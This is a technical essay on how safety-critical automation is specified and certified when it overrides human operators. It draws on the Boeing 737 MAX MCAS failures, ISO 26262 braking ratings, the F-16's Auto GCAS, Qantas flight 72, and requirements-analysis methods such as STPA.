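Boeing graded an erroneous MCAS activation as major in normal flight, Indonesian accident investigators later reported. It graded the same failure as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the less usual part of the flight envelope, where an aircraft manoeuvres harder. The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined how Boeing met that limit. Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in that part of the envelope. The system could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still comply. The panel objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was never meant for this calculation. Boeing graded the loss of MCAS, a missed intervention, as minor.

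Both hazard ratings for an erroneous MCAS activation depended on the pilot responding quickly. Boeing assumed that a pilot would need one second to recognise the problem and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move a little over one degree in those four seconds, which a pilot could easily correct.

The four-second response time came from FAA instructions for test flights, in which pilots deliberately wait before correcting a fault they know is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the figure, and cited a NASA study in which active airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the MAX, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation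 in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight, and it had no overall limit on how far repeated activations could move the stabiliser. Boeing's engineers had analysed vane failures for the aircraft as a whole, but only in what they took to be the worst case, in which one vane stopped working and the other gave false readings. That case was already catastrophic without MCAS, so they didn't repeat the analysis when they added it. They therefore overlooked the more likely case, in which one vane gave false readings and the other worked.

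#### The increase in authority

Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this case. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. The maximum movement per activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had analysed the safety of Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the panel saw no documented safety analysis of either revision. Boeing had concluded that high speed was the critical case because a given stabiliser movement has more effect there. That comparison assumes equal movements, but the low-speed movement was four times as large.

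Boeing also concluded that several erroneous activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would bring the stabiliser back after each. If they didn't, the movements would add up. If a pilot took ten seconds to react, the first activation alone would move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees.

#### What the pilots did

A faulty vane triggered MCAS on three flights before regulators grounded the fleet. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew from Bali to Jakarta with a replacement vane that read 21 degrees too high. After several activations the crew, who had a third pilot travelling with them in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and completed the flight.

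The same aircraft took off the next morning as flight 610, with the same fault and 189 people on board. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered each push with the thumb switches, but neither pilot used the cutout switches. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and within about a minute the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

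On 10 March 2019 a vane failed just after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Boeing and the FAA had already told crews to use the cutout switches, and the pilots did so roughly half a minute after MCAS first activated, but the stabiliser was already far out of position. The switches disconnected its electric motor, so the pilots had to move it by turning a wheel by hand, and the aircraft was flying so fast that air loads made the wheel too hard to turn. They appear to have switched the motor back on. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

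The two crashes killed 346 people (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2019). In both, the faulty vane made it necessary for the pilots to intervene but also made it harder for them to do so, because it set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with messages about unreliable speed and altitude. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would distract the crew from noticing the stabiliser.

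Some pilots and commentators argued that a competent crew should have recognised a runaway stabiliser, for which the 737 has a standard procedure. The first Lion Air crew showed that the procedure could work, but they had an extra pilot in the cockpit, and certification has to cover ordinary crews. Flight 302 is stronger evidence against Boeing's assumption, because its pilots used the right switches but found them too late.

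#### How the credited response lowered the rigour

If Boeing had treated the pilots' response as uncertain, an erroneous activation would have been classified as catastrophic, and the ban on single failures would have forced Boeing to use both vanes. The vanes' reliability was a lesser problem than Boeing's mistaken requirement. The MAX fleet had flown about a million hours when it was grounded, so three activations give a rate of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This is well within the one in 10,000 that Boeing's calculation allowed, but 3,000 times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

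The hazard assessment might have revealed this earlier if Boeing had used it to shape the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had the impression that the assessments instead recorded a design engineers had already chosen. Relying on pilots before trying to remove the hazard also went against Boeing's instructions for safe design. The panel recommended that the FAA re-examine every "major" hazard that is mitigated mainly by crew action, to see whether it could be catastrophic.

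In its review of the repaired aircraft, FAA (2022) treats the single vane, the repeated commands and MCAS's authority over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. The new software compares both vanes, activates once for each high-angle event and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it with the column. Boeing also had to explain how its hazard assessments for the whole aircraft and for individual systems fitted together. It wrote a document on this after a September 2019 meeting with an advisory board, according to FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

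### Unintended braking under ISO 26262

The car industry gives partial credit for a human response. ISO 26262 asks engineers to combine each malfunction with a driving situation and to rate the result on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how common the situation is. E4 covers situations that make up more than 10 per cent of driving time, and E3 those that make up 1 to 10 per cent.
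- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3. In C1 at least 99 per cent of people could avoid the harm, in C2 at least 90 per cent, and in C3 fewer than that.

A car and a lorry 25 metres behind it are both travelling at 90 km/h when the car brakes fully for no reason, decelerating at 8 metres per second squared. If the lorry driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the lorry hits the car at a relative speed of about 52 km/h. People in the car could die, so the severity is S3. Cars often have traffic close behind them on busy roads, so an engineer might choose E4 for exposure. The lorry driver can do little, and the car's driver has less than three seconds to notice the mistake and cancel the braking, which suggests C3 for controllability.

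S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D, the strictest level. With the same severity and exposure, the level falls as controllability improves.

| Controllability of unintended braking (S3, E4) | People able to avoid harm | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | ASIL D |
| C2 | 90% or more | ASIL C |
| C1 | 99% or more | ASIL B |
| C0 | Controllable in general | No ASIL |

Engineers can reproduce the standard's full table by adding the severity, exposure and controllability digits, as long as none is zero. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Each step in exposure or controllability is roughly a factor of ten, so adding the digits roughly multiplies the probabilities.

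Engineers can improve controllability by changing what the software can do. Suppose an independent limiter lets the car brake for no more than half a second unless a second sensor confirms the obstacle. A false alarm would then slow the car by only 14 km/h. The lorry would close the gap by about 6 metres and miss the car by 19 metres, even if its driver took the same 1.5 seconds to react. The main software might need only ASIL B, but the limiter would inherit the stricter level because safety would depend on the limiter. The drawback is that the car would also slow by only 14 km/h in a real emergency if the second sensor missed the obstacle.

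An off switch can also improve controllability, but only if the driver can use it in time. A menu setting that disables emergency braking can't help a driver whose car is already braking with a lorry behind it. Letting the driver cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator might help, if most drivers would do so within a second or two.

Controllability is therefore the figure most worth testing, and a convincing test needs many people. The standard suggests 20 valid trials as a basic indication. If all 20 drivers avoid harm, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that at least about 86 per cent of drivers would. At the same confidence, C2 requires 90 per cent, which takes 29 successes without a failure, and C1 requires 99 per cent, which takes 299. A developer who claims C1 after testing 20 drivers is relying mostly on judgement, as Boeing did when it assumed that pilots would respond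 within four seconds.

Missed braking usually receives a much lower level than false braking, because the driver is supposed to be braking anyway. This is sensible as long as drivers remain attentive, but if they come to rely on the system, the same failure becomes less controllable and the original rating is too low.

#### What the numerical targets cover

ISO 26262 sets numerical failure targets only for random hardware failures, such as a memory chip wearing out. For the hardware behind an ASIL D function, the usual target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. The target is 10⁻⁷ for ASIL C and, as a recommendation, for ASIL B. ASIL A has none. For software, the level determines which development and testing methods the standard recommends, and the standard sets no target failure rate.

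A target of 10⁻⁸ per hour is ten times looser than aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, and cars are in use for far more hours than aircraft. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, or 100 billion hours at an average of 30 mph. If every vehicle in the United States had a braking system whose hardware just met the target, about 1,000 dangerous hardware failures would occur each year. Many would do no harm, because the situations covered by the exposure rating are common but not constant.

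The targets also leave out wrongful braking that occurs without a malfunction, which falls under ISO 21448. That standard has no ASILs and requires developers to set and justify their own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk.

### How much an off switch is worth

The two procedures count human recovery differently but use the same arithmetic. If s is the rate of wrongful interventions per hour and q is the probability that one ends in catastrophe, the rate of catastrophes per hour is s × q. (In the earlier comparison of designs with and without an off switch, q stood for the operator's chance of being right.)

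For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the software may intervene wrongly at the following rates:

| Chance that a wrongful intervention ends in catastrophe (q) | Wrongful interventions allowed per hour (s) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ |

If pilots can use an off switch to stop 99 out of 100 mistaken interventions before they do harm, the software can intervene wrongly 100 times as often as it could without the switch, with passengers equally safe. This is a large benefit, especially because lower failure rates are very hard to demonstrate.

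The calculation only works if q describes what pilots do in the actual emergency. MCAS activated wrongly on three flights, and two of them crashed. This suggests a q of about 0.67, although with only three flights, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Even the lowest value in that range is nine times the 0.01 in the table. The estimate also combines flights from before and after crews were warned, and the warning should have made recovery more likely.

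In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts used almost exactly the optimistic value, assuming that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to another MCAS failure. They still estimated that the unrepaired fleet would suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime, according to the House Transportation Committee. The aircraft kept flying, and the second crash happened three months later.

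A manufacturer can't enter q = 0.01 in its 25.1309 analysis, but estimating q still shows the design team how much the system relies on the pilots. If the system meets the 10⁻⁹ limit only when q is below 0.01, the team needs either evidence from hundreds of ordinary crews caught by surprise or a design that relies less on the pilots.

### How reliable a pilot lockout would have to be

A lockout removes the off switch. Let d be the rate at which pilots deliberately crash airliners, per flight hour, and let e be the share of those crashes that a lockout would prevent. The lockout saves more aircraft than it destroys if e × d is greater than s × q.

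Deliberate crashes are rare. Investigators attributed three losses of large passenger jets between 1996 and 2025 to a pilot's deliberate actions: EgyptAir flight 990 in 1999, LAM Mozambique flight 470 in 2013 and Germanwings flight 9525 in 2015. Egypt disputes the American finding on flight 990. Three more losses are suspected to have been deliberate. Indonesian investigators could not determine why SilkAir flight 185 crashed in 1997, though their American counterparts blamed a pilot. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 has been missing since 2014. American officials told reporters that the China Eastern crash of 2022 looked intentional. This count excludes the flydubai attack because the aircraft landed.

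Boeing's annual accident statistics imply that the world's large jets flew roughly 1.5 billion hours in those 30 years. Three deliberate crashes give a d of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and six give 4 × 10⁻⁹. With so few events, chance could have changed the count substantially. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.4 × 10⁻⁹, the lower bound if only three crashes were deliberate, to 9 × 10⁻⁹, the upper bound if all six were.

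The value of e is a guess, because nobody has built such a system for airliners. A steep dive would be fairly easy to detect, but the Germanwings co-pilot descended at a normal rate, and a lockout might not have detected the danger until the aircraft was close to the mountains. The table assumes a lockout would prevent half of all deliberate crashes.

| Basis for the estimate | Deliberate crashes per hour (d) | Break-even rate of crashes caused by the lockout (s × q) |
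|---|---|---|
| Three crashes, low end of interval | 0.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Three crashes | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Six crashes | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Six crashes, high end of interval | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

Based on the count of three crashes, the break-even rate equals the certification limit of 10⁻⁹, so a lockout that just met the limit would destroy as many aircraft as it saved. It would destroy five times as many as it saved if the true rate of deliberate crashes is at the low end of the range, but would save more than four for each one it destroyed if the rate is at the high end.

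This comparison favors the lockout, because the certification limit applies to each failure condition separately. A lockout could activate by mistake, fail to return control after a false alarm, or lose its guidance during the automatic landing. If each of these caused a crash once in a billion hours, the total would be 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, more than the benefit in every row except the last. Attackers who seized control of the system would add to that total, at a rate nobody can estimate from component data. Other measures against rogue pilots, such as better medical screening, would reduce d and leave the lockout with fewer crashes to prevent.

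The designers could improve the balance by making a wrongful lockout survivable. If the automatic system landed the aircraft safely nine times out of ten, q would fall to 0.1 and the tolerable rate of wrongful lockouts would rise tenfold, to 10⁻⁸ per hour based on the count of three crashes. The landing system would have to work in bad weather, with failed engines and at whatever airport is within reach, because a wrongful lockout could happen on any flight.

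For overrides that address more common accidents, the certification limit can be stricter than the break-even rate. An override that prevented 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour and caused 10⁻⁸ would prevent ten for each one it caused. 25.1309 would still not allow it, because the rule limits the harm from a system's failures and does not subtract the accidents that the system prevents.

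## Writing the rules for when the software takes over and lets go

A hazard assessment may limit how often an emergency brake can stop the car wrongly, for example to once in ten million hours. To write the code, a programmer also needs rules that specify, for every combination of speed, distance and sensor reading, whether the car brakes, how hard and for how long. Together, these rules form the intervention specification.

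### What an intervention specification contains

A complete specification answers eight questions. The table gives illustrative answers for an imaginary emergency brake on a car travelling at 20 metres per second.

| Element | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When does the software act? | Impact is less than 0.9 seconds away on the current path |
| Evidence | What must the sensors show? | Radar and camera both report the obstacle for 0.2 seconds |
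| Command | How strong is the action, and how long can it last? | Up to 8 metres per second squared, for 3 seconds at most |
| Release | When does the software let go? | The car has stopped, the path is clear, or the driver floors the accelerator |
| Disagreement | What happens if the sensors conflict? | Warn the driver and brake gently for half a second |
| Priority | Which other automation does it overrule? | It overrules cruise control, but stability control can ease the brake on any wheel |
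| Information | What does the operator see and hear? | A tone when braking starts, and a lamp whenever the system is unavailable |
| Restart | What happens after the computer restarts? | Discard all tracked obstacles and stay off until both sensors pass a test |

The lower rows are easy to neglect because they matter only once the software has acted or something else has gone wrong. Suppose a dip in battery voltage restarts the computer halfway through an emergency stop. If the specification has no rule for this, a programmer will choose whether the brakes release or stay on, perhaps without realising it is a safety decision. MCAS had gaps of this kind. Boeing limited each movement of the stabiliser but not the total, and most pilots did not know the function existed.

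None of the main standards sets out all eight questions. ISO 26262 comes closest, since it calls for engineers to consider the safe state, the operating modes and the time available before a fault causes harm, but only for malfunctions. DO-178C requires reviewers to check that software requirements are accurate, consistent, verifiable and compliant with the system requirements, but a rule that releases the brakes after every restart could pass all of those checks.

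### Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision system

The design of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) resolves most of these questions in a way outsiders can follow. The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), a notice from the US military's media service, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

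#### The ranking of its requirements

The designers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third, even though avoiding collisions is the only reason to install the system. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version of such software, explains that pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them without its protection. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* uses the same reasoning to rank preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

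The ranking determines what the software does when the evidence is poor. For example, if it can't verify the aircraft's attitude, it inhibits itself, because a pull-up based on a false attitude could steer the aircraft into the ground. Railway engineers choose the opposite default because their systems have a safe state.

Taken literally, though, the ranking would favour a system that never acted, so designers also need numbers. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) proposed some for light civil aircraft in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study that the FAA sponsored but has not adopted as policy. They distinguish a nuisance activation, in which the system works as designed but acts unnecessarily or too early, from an erroneous one, caused by a fault such as a mistake in the terrain database.

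| Event | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation, cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains | 10⁻³ |
| Nuisance activation, flying continuously low among mountains | 10⁻¹ |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk, en route | 10⁻⁵ |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk, near an airport | 10⁻⁴ |
| Failure to clear the terrain | 10⁻³ |

The system is allowed to fail to clear terrain 100 times as often as it is allowed to endanger an aircraft en route, even though failing to clear terrain is usually fatal. LeClair and colleagues accept this because the aircraft would have crashed anyway. They would judge the system by a risk ratio, which divides the risk of collision when the system is in use by the risk when it is not. If 100 aircraft would have crashed without the system, and it saves 90 of them but causes 5 new crashes, 15 aircraft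 still crash and the ratio is 0.15. Unlike 25.1309, this ratio takes into account the accidents the system prevents.

The limit near airports is harder to defend because it is ten times looser than the en-route limit, yet aircraft there have the least height in which to recover from a mistake. LeClair and colleagues took the figures from FAA guidance on systems that prevent mid-air collisions, where the ground matters less. Their remedy is to suppress most activations during take-off and landing, which reduces wrongful interventions but causes more missed ones.

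#### How the software computes the trigger

Auto GCAS has a monitor and a controller. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and looks up the terrain height along it in an onboard database. If a collision is imminent, the controller rolls the wings level and pulls up. The F-16 can climb so steeply that this one manoeuvre is enough. For slower aircraft, the FAA VAIL project describes a choice of at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

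To avoid interfering, the software has to wait until there is barely enough height left to recover. The height a pull-up needs is roughly v²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1)), where v is the speed, γ the dive angle, g the acceleration of gravity and n the strength of the pull in multiples of g. This formula treats the pull-up as an arc of a circle.

An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second needs about 140 metres of height to pull out at 5 g, which is roughly what its system pulls. It also descends 100 metres for every second it spends rolling upright. At 2 g, about the most that certified civil autopilots command, pulling out would take about 550 metres, so the software would have to act four seconds earlier, when an alert pilot might still be intending to pull up. Light aircraft can use weaker pull-ups because they are slower. At 60 metres per second, a 2 g recovery from the same dive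 angle needs about 50 metres.

Engineers can also define "too early" mathematically. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) requires at least one control input to reach its maximum between the activation and the closest approach to the ground. If the aircraft can clear the terrain without any input reaching its maximum, the software could have taken over later. This gives testers a clear criterion but leaves little margin for a gust or an error in the terrain database, so a designer who adopts it needs a safety margin elsewhere.

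#### Release and pilot override

When the terrain is clear, the F-16's system returns control to the pilot. LeClair and colleagues list other options for civil aircraft. The autopilot can stay engaged until the pilot disconnects it, or it can return to its state before the activation. Staying engaged suits a pilot who is still unconscious, but a pilot who was flying by hand may not expect the autopilot to stay engaged.

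The F-16's pilot can also override the system during a recovery, according to Defence Blog. For the civil version, LeClair and colleagues require a manual disconnect that returns control immediately, and they expect most designs to use the existing autopilot button. The pilot then doesn't have to search for an unfamiliar switch near the ground.

#### Testing and record

An American and Swedish team tested an early version of the automatic ground collision avoidance system on an F-16D in 1998. In 29 flights they flew more than 350 test manoeuvres, including dives at the ground and mountainsides. They wanted to show that the system prevented crashes and to find out where it would interfere with ordinary combat flying. The US Air Force's 416th Flight Test Squadron tested the later version before the fleet received it in 2014.

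The civil prototype has had far less testing. LeClair and colleagues flew it for 61.3 hours and reported few nuisance activations and critical deficiencies in the software. Even with no nuisance activations, 61 hours would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about one in 20 hours, whereas the goal for cruising flight is one in 1,000 hours.

The F-16 system has built a strong record since September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, more recently counted at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one case in which an allied pilot lost consciousness on a training flight and the system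 rolled the aircraft upright.

The record of misses is less certain. The FAA VAIL project reports that no F-16 flew into terrain in the first eight years or so after installation, while the Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Twelve rescues with no misses would be consistent with either figure, but also with a system that misses one crash in five, because the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 22 per cent. A count of rescues also leaves out how often the system interrupts pilots who are in full control, a failure its designers ranked as more important to avoid than a miss.

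### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board when its flight computers suddenly pushed the nose down. People who weren't wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. The aircraft lost 650 feet before the crew recovered, and less than three minutes later the computers pushed the nose down again, by a smaller amount. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

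The computers were protecting the aircraft from a stall that was not happening. The A330 has three units that supply air data, including the angle of attack, and one of them had begun to send brief false values, or spikes. The spikes were about 50 degrees, when the true angle was about 2. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably labelled one kind of data as another, so the computers received an altitude as an angle of attack.

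Airbus had written a rule for filtering out such spikes. The flight computers normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2. They also compared each unit's reading with the median of all three, and the rule worked as follows:

- If unit 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, the computers ignored the current readings and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- If a unit stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight.
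- When the 1.2 seconds ended, they went back to the current average.

A single short spike did no harm because it ended before the computers checked the readings again, and a long one caused them to reject the unit. But if a second spike was present 1.2 seconds after a short one began, the first was too brief for the computers to reject the unit, and they resumed using the current average just as the second spike affected it. Readings of 2 and 50 degrees, for example, would average 26 degrees, far above the threshold for stall protection. Two separate functions responded to the false angle and together commanded 10 degrees of nose-down elevator.

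The software on the Qantas flight followed its specification, so this was a failure of validation. Airbus had specified how to handle a single spike and a lasting error, but not spikes 1.2 seconds apart. On Lufthansa flight 1829, the voting rule failed because two frozen vanes gave matching readings. Taking the median of the three readings would have filtered out the Qantas spikes, but not the error from the frozen vanes.

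Ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal the gap. The ATSB knew of only three times this type of unit had produced such spikes in more than 128 million hours of operation. The spikes are known to have caused a pitch-down only once, on Flight 72, in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That rate, about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, would meet the limit for a hazardous failure condition but not for a catastrophic one. Airbus later redesigned the rule.

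### How often accidents trace to requirements

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has studied software accidents since the 1980s, argues that nearly all of them come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The claim is plausible, but nobody has a complete list of software accidents to test it against.

The most widely cited figures come from *Out of Control*, in which the UK Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. It attributed 44 per cent of them mainly to the specification, 15 per cent to design and implementation, and 21 per cent to changes made after the system entered service. The sample is small, and many of the systems were simple. Assigning each incident one main cause also takes judgement, since an investigator can argue that the specification should have prevented almost any accident.

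In 1993 Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory analysed a larger dataset, but of errors found before launch: 387 software errors from the testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors with safety consequences arose most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Neither study supports Leveson's "nearly all", but both suggest that a team that spends its whole safety budget on checking code will miss major sources of safety problems.

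### Completeness criteria

Engineers can use a checklist to find missing requirements. Matthew Jaffe, Leveson and two colleagues published one in 1991 for software that controls physical processes. Its criteria are not specific to one product, so engineers can apply them without first imagining a particular accident.

Some criteria concern inputs. For every software state, the specification must define a response to every possible input and to the absence of an expected one. It must also limit how old data can be before the software stops using it. Other criteria concern start-up, when the software's information about its surroundings may be out of date. For example, an emergency brake that restarts after half a second may still have an obstacle in memory that the car has already passed.

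For each item the software shows the operator, the specification must state which events make it appear, change and disappear. Suppose Auto GCAS displays a warning during a pull-up. If the warning disappears when the aircraft is clear of the terrain but the software keeps control for another second, the pilot may begin to fly too early. If it stays on after the software lets go, the pilot may keep waiting after the recovery has ended. A programmer could introduce either error by accident unless the specification ties the warning's removal to the handover.

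The criteria take little effort to apply, but these three questions about displays cover only information the designers have already decided to show. They would not have prompted Boeing to tell pilots about MCAS. For flight 72, a reviewer working through the inputs would have had to define what happens if a bad reading arrives at the end of the 1.2-second waiting period. That might have exposed the gap, but only if the reviewer treated the end of the period as a separate state.

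### Deriving requirements from unsafe control actions

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Leveson developed, engineers first list the losses they want to prevent. They draw a diagram of who or what controls the aircraft, including the pilot, and then identify how each command could be unsafe. The controller might fail to give it, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the engineers work out what could cause each unsafe command and write a requirement to prevent it.

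Applied to Auto GCAS's pull-up command, the method could produce these requirements:

| Unsafe command | How it could come about | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No pull-up while an unconscious pilot descends towards terrain | The pilot slumps against the stick, and the software treats the pressure as an override | Only a deliberate action distinct from stick pressure shall cancel a pull-up |
| A pull-up while another aircraft is close above | The terrain database contains no traffic | The system shall check for nearby aircraft and coordinate the recovery with any system that avoids them |
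| A pull-up that stops too soon | The aircraft clears one ridge and the software hands control to a pilot who is still unconscious | The system shall release the aircraft in level or climbing flight and be ready to act again, unless the pilot has cancelled |

An analysis that starts from broken parts could miss these cases, because every component, including the stick, the database and the release rule, works as designed. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a combined system, developed by the company and the US government, that avoids both the ground and other aircraft.

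Several studies have compared STPA with older methods, especially failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail and traces the consequences. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for American utilities, had expert teams apply different methods to the same nuclear plant system. By Leveson's account, only the STPA team found the sequence of events behind a real incident that the analysts had not been told about. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one incident, and a different team might have found the sequence with another method.

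Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner ran a controlled experiment in 2015 in which 21 students applied STPA, FMEA and fault trees to safety-critical software. STPA covered more kinds of safety requirement but took beginners longer. In 2019, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a car's forward collision avoidance system, which is much closer to an override, and found that the two methods gave similar results.

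The evidence therefore supports using STPA alongside an older method, not in place of one. ISO 21448 includes an example of STPA in an annex but does not require it. Whichever method engineers use, they have to supply the scenarios. An STPA team that did not know about data spikes could write "the computers shall not push the nose down when the aircraft is not near a stall" and still approve Airbus's filter.

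### An arbiter between the pilot and MCAS

Auto GCAS must be ready to act again, whereas Boeing's repaired MCAS activates only once for each high-angle event. Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, argued that this limit goes too far and that neither the pilot nor the software should always have priority.

The three University of Michigan researchers designed an arbiter that tests the sensor data before MCAS can act. It estimates the angle of attack once from the aircraft's motion through the air and once from an aerodynamic model, and discards estimates that disagree. It then rejects any vane whose reading differs too much from the remaining estimate. MCAS can act as often as the angle requires if at least one vane passes, but does nothing if both fail.

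They used 225 simulated take-offs and 100 landings to check that their model flew realistically, then compared the arbiter with both versions of MCAS in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. In some tests they made one vane's reading jump to a fixed value, drift, or stay too high by a constant amount. The simulated pilot waited five seconds, then turned the stabiliser's trim wheel at 3.5 turns per second. In other tests the pilot caused the danger by pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled.

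| Version | False reading from one vane | Longest pilot delay that still allows recovery from a stall at 50° nose-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original MCAS | Crash once the error is large enough to trigger MCAS | 5.6 seconds |
| Repaired MCAS | Recovery in every test | 3.9 seconds |
| Arbiter | Recovery in every test | Nearly 2 seconds longer than with the repaired MCAS |

The arbiter thus combined the repaired version's resistance to a faulty vane with the original version's help in a stall. But MCAS was not meant to perform the stall recovery that the test measures, and a nose-up angle of 50 degrees is far steeper than an airliner flies in normal service. The original version's shorter recovery time there is weak evidence that the repaired version is less safe overall.

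Curran and colleagues also say that the arbiter can handle two bad vanes at once, which would matter in an event like Lufthansa flight 1829. They base this claim on the algorithm, because the sensor tests they describe corrupted only one vane. The estimates draw on the aircraft's other air data, so ice that affected several sensors could make both the estimates and the vane readings wrong. The researchers excluded software faults and combinations of sensor errors from the study.

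Another limitation is that the simulated pilot reacts after a fixed delay and turns the wheel at a constant speed, whereas several false alerts were distracting the MAX crews. Curran and colleagues also reconstructed MCAS from public documents, so limits from their model, such as 5.6 seconds, may not hold for the aircraft. They recommend hundreds of hours of simulator trials with real pilots before anyone uses the arbiter in flight, and would give pilots a way to disable it.

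The arbiter also doesn't take into account what the pilot is trying to do. It tests the sensors, and if they pass, MCAS can repeatedly push the nose down against the pilot's commands. The sensor readings would be the same whether a pilot pulled up hard to clear a ridge or out of confusion, so the arbiter would treat both cases alike.

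## Deciding how many scenarios to specify and test

Airbus's filter for false angle readings failed on Qantas flight 72 because nobody had specified what should happen when two spikes arrived 1.2 seconds apart. Every team that writes intervention rules risks leaving a similar gap, so it has to decide which situations to describe and test, and when the list is long enough.

### Why nobody can test everything

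Suppose the right response of an emergency brake depends on ten factors: the car's speed, the type of obstacle, its movement, its position in the lane, the curve of the road, the grip of the surface, the light, the weather, the distance to the traffic behind and the driver's actions. If each factor has five possible values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing them all on a track, at ten minutes each, would take 186 years without a break.

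Simulation makes this number manageable. If a simulated run takes ten seconds, a thousand processors can finish all the combinations in about 27 hours. But these scenarios do not include timing. If the driver can start to act at any of 50 moments, and the obstacle can change course at any of 50, the number of scenarios rises 2,500-fold to about 24 billion. The same processors would then need almost eight years, and would have to start again whenever the software changed.

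### Grouping scenarios into classes

Engineers reduce the number of scenarios by grouping situations in which they expect the software to respond in the same way. They test one or two situations from each group, plus values on either side of each boundary, where programmers often make mistakes. If there are ten factors, cutting each from five values to three reduces the combinations from 9.8 million to 59,049.

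The boundaries between scenario classes determine what the tests can find. The braking rule discussed earlier, which ignored stationary objects above 80 km/h, suggests one class below 80 km/h and another above it. The broken-down lorry approached at 110 km/h belongs to the upper class, and a test of it would pass because the expected result comes from the same faulty rule. An engineer could instead base the classes on whether the driver can still avoid the obstacle by braking, only by swerving, or not at all. If the engineer also works out the right response without consulting the specification, the test can show that the rule is wrong.

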